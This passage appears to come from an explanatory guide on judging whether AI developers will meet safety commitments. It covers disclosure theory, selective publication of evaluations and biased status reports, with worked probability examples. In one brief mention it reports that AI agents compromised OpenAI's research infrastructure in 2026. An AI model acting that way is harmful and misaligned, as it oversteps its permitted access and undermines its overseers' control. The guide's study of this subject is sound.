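Pooling misleads when commitments run late for different reasons, as with policy documents and network security. If a company publishes every document on time, a single pool would make the security work look too likely to finish on time. Once that work ran late, the pool would make the next document look too likely to be late. The reader could use separate pools, but each would have fewer stages.

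A single event can change the pace of several safety projects at once. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training models and restored it with tighter restrictions. The staff time it devoted to safety then grew faster. A disruption like that could delay several projects, and the extra staff time could speed several up. A model that treats seven stages completed in such a period as independent evidence will be too confident.

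### Stating a wide estimate

A reader whose estimate seems too uncertain to publish, such as 40%, can make it useful by adding dates and saying what it depends on. In the example with two possible rates and no pooling, she could write at month 6 that the developer has a 40% chance of meeting its month-12 deadline, an even chance of finishing by month 14 and an 80% chance of finishing by month 26. She should add that the 40% is a weighted average of 64% if the developer is fast and 25% if it is slow. Giving only the range "between 25% and 64%" would be less helpful, because nobody could tell what would make either end correct.

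She can also say in advance how the next report would change her estimate. There is a 22% chance that the developer will have finished everything by month 9. If it has finished only stage one by then, her estimate will be 36%, and if it hasn't finished stage one, about 7%. Publishing these figures beforehand makes it harder to explain away a disappointing report. It also warns readers that the estimate will fall slightly if only stage one is finished by month 9.

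Caron and Ruggeri forecast that work on a pair of pipelines would take between almost exactly the scheduled time and 67% longer, with a central estimate of 23% longer. When the work was 96% complete, it was running about 9% over schedule. The forecast range included this result, but it was so wide that it would have included most results.

Whether the width of the range matters depends on the decision. A board that would prepare a backup whenever the chance of being on time is below 70% can start preparing one now, because both 64% and 25% are below that. If its threshold is 50%, the decision depends on which rate is right. The board would then do better to ask the developer how long its last few monitoring projects took than to wait for another statement about this one.

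## Selective publication and what silence means

A reader waiting for a developer's next statement often gets none. In the two-stage example, month 6 may pass without a report on stage one, or the developer may publish four good test results without saying how many others it has. Economists have studied both situations since about 1980, mostly in sellers and listed companies. Applying their results to AI developers is therefore an analogy, and parts of it fail.

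### The unravelling argument

Under strict enough conditions, a reader could infer from silence exactly what was withheld. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. He can't lie, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she should conclude the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he states the true number.

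The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of the 100 internal systems that need new access controls. Suppose any count of converted systems from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If no developer published its count, readers would assume 50 for each, and a developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 25, so the ones above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer that has converted at least one system has a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can choose which facts about his product to reveal.

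The argument assumes that the developer wants to look as far along as possible. It also needs four other premises:

| Premise | What happens without it | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check what the developer publishes | A developer that is behind can claim the same progress as one that is ahead | Yes for a published document, rarely for work inside the company |
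| Publishing is free | Developers with mediocre news stay silent to avoid the cost | Often not for security work |
| Readers know that the developer has the facts | Silence may mean that there is nothing to report | Usually not |
| Readers draw the right conclusion from silence | A developer can hide bad news from readers who assume the best | Doubtful, judging by experiments |

On the first premise, Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A developer's statement that "we are making strong progress on monitoring" is more like the doctor's claim.

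If every premise held in the two-stage example, a developer that had finished stage one by month 6 would always announce it. Silence would prove that stage one was unfinished, which would put the chance of meeting the deadline at 44%. But unravelling is often incomplete even in ordinary markets. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones do not.

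### Innocent reasons for silence

Milgrom acknowledged that his proof assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI company can verify that the company has reported everything it knows. Outsiders often don't know whether a test has finished, or whether anyone has recently counted the converted systems.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers would withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers can withhold bad news without revealing that they have it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) also examines this explanation.

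Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general formula, which is easy to apply to the 100 systems. Let p be the chance that the developer has no current count, and T the number of converted systems that readers assume when it is silent. A developer that has a count publishes it only if it is above T. The silent developers are then a mixture of those without a count, who average 50, and those with a count below T, who average T/2:

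T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

Solving for T gives:

T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

If there is a 10% chance that the developer has no count, T is 24, so any developer that knows it has converted fewer than 24 systems stays silent. If the chance is 50%, T is 41. Even a 1% chance gives a T of 9, which lets the worst one in eleven stay silent. A small doubt about whether the developer has anything to report therefore stops the unravelling well before full disclosure.

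Smith is sceptical of using this model for company earnings, because a firm must know something about its own earnings. A developer likewise knows whether it has finished building a monitoring system. But Smith notes that the model also covers managers who know the facts and don't care about the effect of publishing them, and many AI teams are probably like this. They finish a stage when no document is due, and nobody thinks to write a blog post. A forecaster's p should therefore include the chance that the developer had no occasion to report.

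Sometimes a developer later reveals that it had figures it had not published. Kwon describes managers who release figures only after investors have learned of bad news from another source, to show that things are less bad than people fear. If a newspaper reports that a safety project has stalled, and the company replies the next day that it has converted 40 systems, it probably had that count, or one close to it, while it was silent.

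Protecting security and trade secrets is another innocent reason for silence. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release would reduce the value of a company's future cash flows, and details of a new safeguard might qualify. If publishing would harm a developer, it publishes only when the gain in reputation outweighs the harm. In the example of the 100 systems, if that harm equals the harm of appearing to have converted 10 fewer systems, the threshold T satisfies T − 10 = T/2, so developers with fewer than 20 converted systems stay silent.

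That calculation assumes that publishing bad news does the same harm for every developer. It may do more harm in security work, because it can show attackers which defences are unfinished. A responsible developer would then hide a delay even if it cared nothing for its reputation. That is a good reason for silence, but if developers are silent mainly when they are behind, their silence is still evidence of a delay.

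### Silence at month 6

To put a number on a particular silence, a reader needs the developer's reporting rule, which is the probability that it publishes a given statement, or nothing, in each true state of the work. In the two-stage example, if the commitment is unfinished at month 6, there is a 60% chance that the developer has finished stage one. Suppose that a developer that has finished it says so 80% of the time, and one that hasn't always stays silent. The two ways to get silence are:

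stage one finished, but no announcement: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

stage one unfinished: 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

The chance that a silent developer has finished stage one is 0.12/0.52, or 23%. Its chance of meeting the deadline is therefore:

(0.23 × 0.777) + (0.77 × 0.442) = 0.52

Silence lowers the estimate from 64% to 52%, whereas an announcement would have raised it to 78%. At the lower completion rate, which started from a prior of 47%, silence lowers the estimate from 35% to 24%. If an announcement would make a reader more confident, the absence of an expected one must make them less confident.

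The result depends heavily on the 80% figure and on whether developers ever publish bad news. Smith notes that company managers often do, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. The last column below shows the result if a developer that hasn't finished stage one says so half the time.

| Chance that a developer announces a finished stage one | On time after silence, if it never reports an unfinished stage | On time after silence, if it reports an unfinished stage half the time |
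|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 68% |
| 50% | 59% | 64% |
| 80% | 52% | 57% |
| 95% | 47% | 49% |
| 100% | 44% | 44% |

When the developer is equally likely to publish good and bad news, silence leaves the estimate at 64%. When it is more likely to publish bad news than good news, as in the top right of the table, silence raises the estimate slightly.

A reader can estimate the first column from the developer's past reports. Suppose she finds five milestones that the developer had reached by the time of a report, and the reports mentioned four of them. The Beta formula with a = b = 1 gives 5/7, or 71%. With that value in the first column, silence lowers the estimate to 54%. The 71% is probably too high, because she can only count milestones that eventually became public.

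Repeated silence is easy to overrate. Suppose the developer publishes two documents in month 6 and neither mentions stage one. If each document had an independent 80% chance of mentioning a finished stage, the estimate falls to 46%. But if the same person decided what to leave out of both, the second omission adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 52%. From a day on which the developer wouldn't have published anyway, she learns only that time has passed, which the 64% already takes into account.

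The 64% also depends on her knowing that the whole commitment is unfinished, which she may only have inferred from the lack of an announcement. If developers announce 90% of finished commitments, a silent developer may already be done, and the estimate after silence is 58% instead of 52%.

### How people read silence in experiments

Most people seem to judge those who stay silent too generously. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver paired with the sender then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones.

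The unravelling argument implies that every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and that receivers should take silence to mean 1. Senders stayed silent in about 35% of the 7,290 pairings. They reported a 4 or 5 more than 90% of the time, a 3 about 81%, a 2 only 44%, and a 1 11%.

| Version of the experiment | Average number when the sender was silent | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 |
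| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| Feedback after every round, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, receivers overrated silent senders by about half a point. Senders in the fixed-role version later estimated that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average when a sender stayed silent, very close to the actual 2.24. Hiding a 2 was therefore sensible, because receivers guessed higher than 2 on average.

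When subjects learned the true number after each round, receivers overrated silent senders by 0.30 in the first 15 rounds and by only 0.03 in the last 15. In the version with fixed roles and no feedback, the error was still 0.59 at the end. Receivers still made similar errors when the payoffs were ten times as large, and seeing how often senders had reported each number did not significantly change their guesses.

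People who follow AI developers get feedback much more like the kind that failed. They find out months later, if at all, whether a silent developer was behind, and usually about one commitment at a time. So a forecaster should suspect that her first reaction to silence is too generous. She shouldn't assume the worst either, because she often doesn't know whether a developer has anything to report, whereas the receivers in the experiment knew that the sender had a number. People also read silence too generously outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that films withheld from critics before release tended to be worse than others, and that audiences didn't fully allow for this.

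### Late and missing safety reports

In spring 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On April 2, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and the documentation was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI* (2025). Google had still not published the card a week later. Critics said its absence appeared to violate several pledges, including the White House commitments of 2023.

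In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on April 16, Google said that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised regular reports on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on May 9, it removed this promise from the paragraph where it had appeared. A reader who had not copied the original wording could easily have missed the change.

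Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager" in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report seems to have appeared in late June. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) describes that as months after the full release, but Google had tied the report to general availability. As with OpenAI's computing pledge, whether the company was late depends on a definition, in this case of "release".

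In early April, a reader could already rule out the innocent explanation that the tests were unfinished, because Google had said they were done. But slow paperwork, or a policy of documenting previews late, could explain the delay just as well as bad results could. Google's later explanation fits such a policy, and if the company treats all its previews this way, the delay was weak evidence about what the tests found.

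xAI gave outsiders less to go on. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. It did not answer questions about whether a report existed, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI’s newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. That made the silence more suspicious than before, because readers now knew there was something to publish. Secrecy was also a weak excuse, since most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models. Even so, xAI had not published safety reports for earlier versions of Grok. A developer that never publishes results is silent about good ones too.

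A reporting rule can also change. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by its models and announced a system for tracking and reporting them. The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been sporadic and less frequent than they should have been. It now plans to lean towards disclosing incidents even when their importance is unclear. A month without disclosures in 2025 was therefore poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong at OpenAI, but such a month in 2027 will be better evidence if the company follows its new policy.

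### Four published passes

Selective publication is harder to notice when a developer does publish something. Suppose the developer in the two-stage example says that it ran ten evaluations of its monitoring system and publishes four of them, all passes. The other six could all be failures or all be passes:

lowest possible pass rate: (4 + 0)/10 = 40%

highest possible pass rate: (4 + 6)/10 = 100%

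Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who recommended first working out what the data establish without assumptions about the missing part, then adding assumptions one at a time. If the developer publishes every pass, the six unpublished evaluations failed and the pass rate is exactly 40%. If it publishes 80% of its passes and no failures, about five evaluations passed (4/0.8) and the rate is about 50%.

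Milgrom's article contains a useful assumption for scores. If a salesman can present only a few of his results, he presents the best ones, so a buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one she sees. Say the four published scores are 92, 88, 85 and 81 out of 100, with an average of 86.5. With no assumption about the other six, the average of all ten is between 34.6 and 94.6. If the developer published its four best, none of the others can exceed 81, so the average is at most:

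(346 + 6 × 81)/10 = 83.2

The published average is therefore too high even in the best case.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results from 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results at or before launch. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the firm did not count general statements that a company had evaluated a model, and did not extend one model's results to its other sizes and versions. The article also notes that finding no result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The share of these models that the companies tested could therefore be anything from 3.6% to 100%.

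When publication is this rare, silence about a model is almost no evidence that its developer didn't test it. If the companies tested half of the 857 models, they published results for only about 7% of those they tested. A reader who finds no results for a particular model should then lower the chance that it was tested from 50% to 48%.

### When the number of tests is unknown

Readers can calculate the bounds of 40% and 100% only if they know that the developer ran ten evaluations. If it publishes four passes without saying how many evaluations it ran, the lower bound is 4/N for an unknown N. With N = 4 the pass rate is 100%, and with N = 400 it could be 1%. Because N could be large, the lower bound is practically zero, and readers can no longer determine the rate even if they assume that the developer publishes every pass. Milgrom suggested studying the case where a buyer can't verify how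 many results a seller has, but left the problem for others.

An unknown number of attempts also weakens each published pass as evidence. Suppose a good monitoring system passes a certain test 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If the developer ran the test once, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, in favour of a good system. If it was free to run the test up to ten times and publish the first pass, a good system is almost certain to produce one, and a bad system will do so with probability:

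1 − 0.80^10 = 0.89

The ratio is then about 1.1, so the published pass provides almost no evidence, even though it is true. The reader can recover most of the lost information if the developer states how many tests and attempts there were, or lists them before testing starts.

### Correcting for unpublished results

Medical researchers and social scientists have a similar problem, because journals prefer striking findings. They sometimes correct for it with a selection model, which estimates how likely each kind of result is to reach publication and gives more weight to the kinds that usually don't. Suppose a developer publishes six passes and one failure, an apparent pass rate of 86%. If it is four times as likely to publish a pass as a failure, the one published failure stands for four, and the corrected rate is:

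6/(6 + 4) = 60%

Estimating the factor of four is the hard part. In 2019 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy described two ways to estimate such factors for academic research. One uses replications, in which researchers repeat published studies and report the results whatever they are. If journals had ignored the results when choosing the original studies, a repeat of the same size would find a larger effect about as often as a smaller one. If many originals are just above the threshold for statistical significance and their repeats fall below it, researchers can use that pattern to estimate how strongly journals favoured significant results.

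The other method compares many studies of different sizes. Results from small studies should scatter more widely than those from large ones around the same average, so a shortage of small studies with weak results is a sign of selection. The method works only if the true effect is unrelated to the size of the study.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a replication would be for an outside group to rerun all ten evaluations and publish every result. If five passed and five failed, and the developer had published four of the passes and one of the failures, its publication rates would be 80% for passes and 20% for failures. A factor of four could come from the ratio of those rates. The factor is very uncertain with so few results. One more published failure would reduce it to two and raise the corrected rate in the example above from 60% to 75%.

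Academic researchers can draw on dozens of comparable studies, and they assume that journals select them in a stable way. But a single developer runs few evaluations and changes them with every model, and its publication habits may change with its management. A selection model works by giving extra weight to published failures, so it also needs the developer to publish some. If a developer has run ten evaluations and published only four, all passes, the reader can say only that the pass rate is between 40% and 100%.

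## Reports written by the team that owns the schedule

So far we have assumed that developers may leave things out but that whatever they publish is true. A report written by the team that owns the schedule can also be false, because the team may misjudge its own progress (error) or describe the work as further along than it believes it is (bias). Most of the research on this comes from software and government projects, so applying it to AI developers is again an analogy.

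### How error and bias combine

Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, modelled status reporting in two steps. A manager first forms a belief about the project, which may be wrong, and then writes a report, which may be rosier than the belief. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) calls the combined effect "distortion". It finds that distortion can make the reported status very different from the true one, and that the size of the difference depends heavily on the amount of bias.

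In an invented example, managers rate projects green (on course), amber (in some trouble) or red (in serious trouble). They judge green and red projects correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise mistake them for amber. They judge amber projects correctly 60% of the time, and otherwise are equally likely to think them green or red. When managers believe a project is amber or red, they report it as one colour better half the time.

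| True state | Manager believes green / amber / red | Manager reports green / amber / red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 80% / 20% / 0% | 90% / 10% / 0% |
| Amber | 20% / 60% / 20% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Red | 0% / 20% / 80% | 10% / 50% / 40% |

For example, managers report an amber project as green 50% of the time. They believe it is green 20% of the time, and another 30% of the time (0.60 × 0.50) they believe it is amber but improve the rating. They report a red project as green 10% of the time, when they mistake it for amber and then improve the rating. In this example, neither the mistake nor the improved rating alone could turn a red project into a green report.

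If there are equally many projects of each colour, 80% of green reports would come from green projects without bias, but only 60% do with it (90/(90 + 50 + 10)). With bias, an amber report is also more likely to come from a red project than from an amber one. A red report is as reliable as before, because the bias halves the numbers of both correct and mistaken red reports. If a developer's bias is always optimistic, a reader should discount its good news and accept its bad news nearly as reported.

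### A claim that stage one is finished

In the two-stage example, 60% of the commitments that are unfinished at month 6 have got through stage one. Suppose a developer that has finished stage one always says so, and one that hasn't says so half the time. The two ways to get the claim are:

stage one finished: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

stage one unfinished: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

The chance that the claim is true is 0.60/0.80, or 75%, and the chance of meeting the deadline is:

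(0.75 × 0.777) + (0.25 × 0.442) = 0.69

The claim therefore raises the estimate from 64% to 69%, compared with 78% if the reader knew it was true. At the lower completion rate, it raises the estimate from 35% to 41%, compared with 55%.

| Chance that a developer claims an unfinished stage is finished | Chance that the claim is true | Chance of meeting the deadline, given the claim |
|---|---|---|
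| 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 25% | 86% | 73% |
| 50% | 75% | 69% |
| 75% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 60% | 64% |

The calculation doesn't depend on whether error or bias produced the false claims. For instance, a team might wrongly believe 20% of the time that it has finished, perhaps because it hasn't yet found the faults that will need rework. If it also makes the claim 37.5% of the time when it knows better, its total rate of false claims is again 50%:

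0.20 + (0.80 × 0.375) = 0.50

The cause of an inaccurate report matters when the reader decides what to ask for next. If she suspects error, she needs a test result, because the team believes what it wrote and asking whether it is sure won't help much. If she suspects bias, someone who knows the work but has no stake in the date could tell her the truth.

Mild optimism at several levels of an organization can produce a false-claim rate of 50% without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer tells a manager about an unfinished stage, the manager tells an executive, and the executive approves the public report. If each has a 20% chance of turning "nearly finished" into "finished", and nobody later corrects it, the probability that the public report is false is 1 − 0.80³, or 49%.

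### What managers say about their own reports

The best-known estimate of bias comes from a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace, which used data from 56 experienced software project managers and a simulation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. So more than 40% of reports were too optimistic and less than 20% were too pessimistic.

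A forecaster can't use 40% as the false-claim rate in the table above, because it is a share of all reports and she needs the share among projects with bad news to hide. If half of the projects were going so well that their managers had nothing to exaggerate, 40% of all reports would be 80% of the reports from the other half. The figure also mixes small exaggerations with false claims that a stage is finished. It comes from only 56 managers, so it is better evidence that optimistic bias is common than of its exact rate.

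Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers for a 2009 study. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers misreported more when the executive above them had more power over their careers and when they trusted that executive less. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government computer systems, found more bias in reports on large, important or weakly controlled projects. A major safety commitment is likely to be important to the company, and outsiders have little control over it.

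In another study the magazine describes, employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought they were responsible for it or that there was still time to fix it. There usually is still time at month 6 of a twelve-month commitment, so false claims may be more common then than at month 11. This is a second reason to discount early assurances, besides the fact that the team doesn't yet know how the work will go.

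These studies mostly rely on what people say about their own conduct, and some respondents presumably play down their misreporting. They also concern what employees tell their bosses. More people review a company's public statements, including lawyers who may remove exaggerations, but the company also has customers and investors to impress. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Bias inside an organisation can reach the public. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, opened on October 1, 2013 and barely worked. Outside consultants had warned of many of its problems in late March, but some members of Congress said officials and contractors had assured them as late as September that the project was on track.

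### Comparing owners' ratings with outsiders'

Surveys can't show how far owners' reports differ from an outsider's, because that requires both to rate the same project. The US government publishes risk ratings of its large computing projects, each assigned by the chief information officer (CIO) of the agency that runs the project. *IT Dashboard* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compares the CIOs' April 2015 ratings of 95 of these projects with GAO's own assessments.

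| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| GAO saw more risk than the CIO | 60 |
| Both gave the same rating | 22 |
| GAO saw less risk than the CIO | 13 |

GAO was more pessimistic than the agencies in 60 of the 73 cases where their ratings differed (82%), whereas random disagreement would have put the figure at about half. Bias could explain this pattern, but so could the way agencies produced their ratings. Agencies had not updated 40 of the ratings that month, and seven agencies had rating processes that didn't focus on current risks. In the extreme case where all 40 old ratings were among the 60 that looked too optimistic, removing them would leave 20 against 13, a difference that could easily be chance. GAO doesn't say how many of the old ratings were among the 60.

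The result also depends on the standard used to judge the ratings. An earlier GAO review, in 2013, covered 80 projects and found 53 ratings consistent with the risk, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. Neither comparison shows who was right, because GAO compared the ratings with its own judgement, not with how the projects turned out. The Defense Department, for example, considers all its major projects risky and rates them relative to one another, so it can call a project low-risk without misleading anyone who knows its scale.

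GAO also found more troubling problems than a disagreement over colours. The Social Security Administration reset the cost and schedule baselines of its projects every year, so a project could fall behind each year and then appear on schedule again. Two departments reclassified computing projects as something else, which took them off the public list. A forecaster who has kept the original wording and dates of an AI company's commitments would notice if the company did either.

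The UK also has owners and outsiders rate its major projects, but it publishes only one rating for each. The annual report from NISTA (2026), the authority that oversees these projects, covers 189 of them and lists 29 as green, 109 as amber and 34 as red. The official responsible for a project supplies its rating unless NISTA has reviewed or actively supported the project in the previous six months, in which case NISTA's rating replaces the official's. The same rule already applied to the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021 to 22* (2022).

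That makes the published ratings more trustworthy, but it prevents readers from measuring the owners' bias. Comparing the average owner's rating with the average NISTA rating wouldn't work, because NISTA gives the most support to projects in trouble, so its ratings would look harsh even if every owner were honest. Readers can sometimes see an owner's reasoning, as when Highways Magazine quoted the official in charge of the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road tunnel. The official acknowledged remaining risks but rated the project green because the measures against them were sufficient. Without a second rating, readers can't easily tell whether the green rating was generous.

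Australia has nearly stopped relying on owners' ratings for its large digital projects. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key figures* shows that 88.3% had an independent rating in 2026, up from 80.3% a year earlier. The share rated medium-high or better barely changed, from 60.7% to 60.0%, but only a few projects switched to an independent rating and the list of projects changed, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against bias in owners' ratings.

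### What a run of slips can reveal

Outsiders rarely get a second rating of an AI developer's progress, but they can use the developer's own reports to test whether its dates are unbiased forecasts. If they are, earlier changes to the dates shouldn't help anyone predict the next change, because a team that expects to add another month in its next report should add it now.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) applied this idea to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so a forecaster who had just raised an estimate tended to raise it again. None of these forecasters owned a schedule, so the result suggests that people revise too slowly even without a deadline to defend.

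Suppose a developer first promises a safeguard by month 12, then changes the date in four reports:

| Report | New target | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 13 | 1.0 |
| Month 6 | Month 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Month 9 | Month 15.5 | 1.0 |
| Month 12 | Month 17 | 1.5 |

Multiplying each slip by the one before it tests whether successive slips are correlated. All three products are 1.5, whereas for an unbiased forecaster they would average zero over many series. One series is weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to be earlier or later, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight.

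The pattern can still improve the forecast. In twelve months, the time left until the target has shrunk by only seven months, from twelve to five. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the remaining five months will take 5 × 12/7 = 8.6 months, and the developer will finish around month 20.6 instead of month 17.

But honest teams can slip repeatedly as well. In the two-stage example, an unbiased team would initially forecast month 8, the average completion date. By month 3, one of three things has happened:

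| State at month 3 | Probability | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one unfinished | 47% | Month 11 | 3.0 months later |
| Only stage one finished | 35% | Month 7 | 1.0 month earlier |
| Everything finished | 17% | Month 1.9, on average | 6.1 months earlier |

Weighted by their probabilities, the changes average zero, as they should. But a reader who follows only unfinished commitments would see an average slip of 1.3 months and wrongly conclude that the team was biased, because she had left out the commitments it finished early. She has to include every commitment that was open at the start, and the test works only if the published date was meant as an average forecast. Dates chosen partly to make people hurry, like those on Anthropic's roadmap, could slip more often than not even if nobody misreported anything.

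A reader can learn more by comparing changes in the final date with the milestones the team reports. An honest team in this example moves its date later while it is stuck on a stage, and earlier if it finishes one quickly. If a developer reports finishing every stage on time but its final date keeps slipping, at least one of those reports is probably too optimistic, or the developer's plan left out some of the work.

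### Too much movement, or too little

If a developer publishes probabilities, there is a second test, from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. People who update correctly change their minds because they are learning something, so on average they should become more certain as their estimates move. Let π be the stated probability. Then:

movement = the sum of (new π − old π)² over all the changes

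uncertainty = π × (1 − π)

When someone starts from a correct estimate and updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads. The probability starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so movement averages 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

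Now suppose a developer gives the chance of meeting its deadline as 80%, 60%, 85%, 55% and 80% in successive reports. Movement is:

0.20² + 0.25² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.255

Uncertainty is 0.16 at both the beginning and the end, so it hasn't fallen. The developer appears to be overreacting to each piece of news, but again a single series can't establish this. Movement is never negative, and for an unbiased forecaster it should average 0.16 by the time the outcome is known, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding twenty times that, or 3.2. The movement in this series is far below 3.2.

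A forecaster with many series can subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each one and test whether the average difference is zero, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only if total movement is at least 3. Commitments that began at 80% and have known outcomes contribute 0.16 each, so the test needs about 19 of them.

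Excess movement isn't a sign of dishonesty. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Careless rounding can also produce it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that random noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected movement at every step, which can make a rational forecaster seem to overreact. If the noise has a standard deviation of five percentage points, ten reports add 10 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.05, almost a third of the 0.16 in the example.

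A developer can also pass the test by never changing its estimate. If it states 80% in every report, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero, so the test can't reveal a problem until outcomes are known. If the developer then misses half of its commitments, average movement is (0.5 × 0.20²) + (0.5 × 0.80²) = 0.34, more than twice the expected 0.16.

Developers usually publish dates, which can't be tested this way unless the developer also states how uncertain they are. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster facing a wide enough range of outcomes. If the developer in the table of slips had said at the start that its date had a standard deviation of two months, the expected sum of its squared revisions could be at most 2² = 4. The actual sum is 6.5, which would be some evidence that the stated uncertainty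 was too small or the dates were biased.

### Why some claims have to be checked

No test of the reports alone can solve the central problem, which is that a slow developer with a strong bias can publish the same reports as a fast, honest one. Take the completion rates from the earlier example, 0.25 per month for a fast developer and 0.10 for a slow one. Among commitments that are unfinished at month 6, the fast developer has finished stage one in 60% and the slow one in 37.5%. If the slow developer also makes the claim for 36% of its unfinished stages, it will report success just as often:

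0.375 + (0.625 × 0.36) = 0.60

| | Fast and honest | Slow and biased |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfinished commitments with a claim that stage one is finished | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those claims that are true | 100% | 62.5% |
| Chance of meeting the deadline, given the claim | 78% | 33% |

A thousand of these reports would let a reader estimate the 60% very precisely, but not choose between 78% and 33%. Statisticians say that the completion rate and the bias are not separately identified. Reports from other months may not help, because the slow developer's bias may change over time. If its false-claim rate were 26% at month 3 and 42% at month 9, its reports would match the fast developer's in those months too.

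Outsiders would eventually be able to tell the two developers apart by their outcomes, since the fast one meets 80% of its deadlines and the slow one 34%. But those outcomes come too late to help judge the current commitment. If outsiders can't inspect the finished monitoring system, the slow developer can also claim to have met deadlines that it missed.

Checking a few claims helps much more than collecting further reports. Suppose the reader thinks the two developers in the table are equally likely, and an outsider inspects five randomly chosen claims. If all five are true, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fast developer is:

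(1/0.625)^5 = 10.5

That makes it 91% likely that the developer is fast and honest. A single false claim would rule this out, although a more realistic model would allow honest teams some errors. The checker has to choose which claims to check, because the developer could otherwise offer five it knows to be true.

Checking a report doesn't always require full access to the work. MIT Sloan Management Review advises executives to ask several people close to a project, at different levels, before trusting its status report. Their agreement adds little if they all rely on the same internal summary. All of this also assumes that checking doesn't change what the team reports, but sometimes it does.

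### When the owner's report beats an outsider's guess

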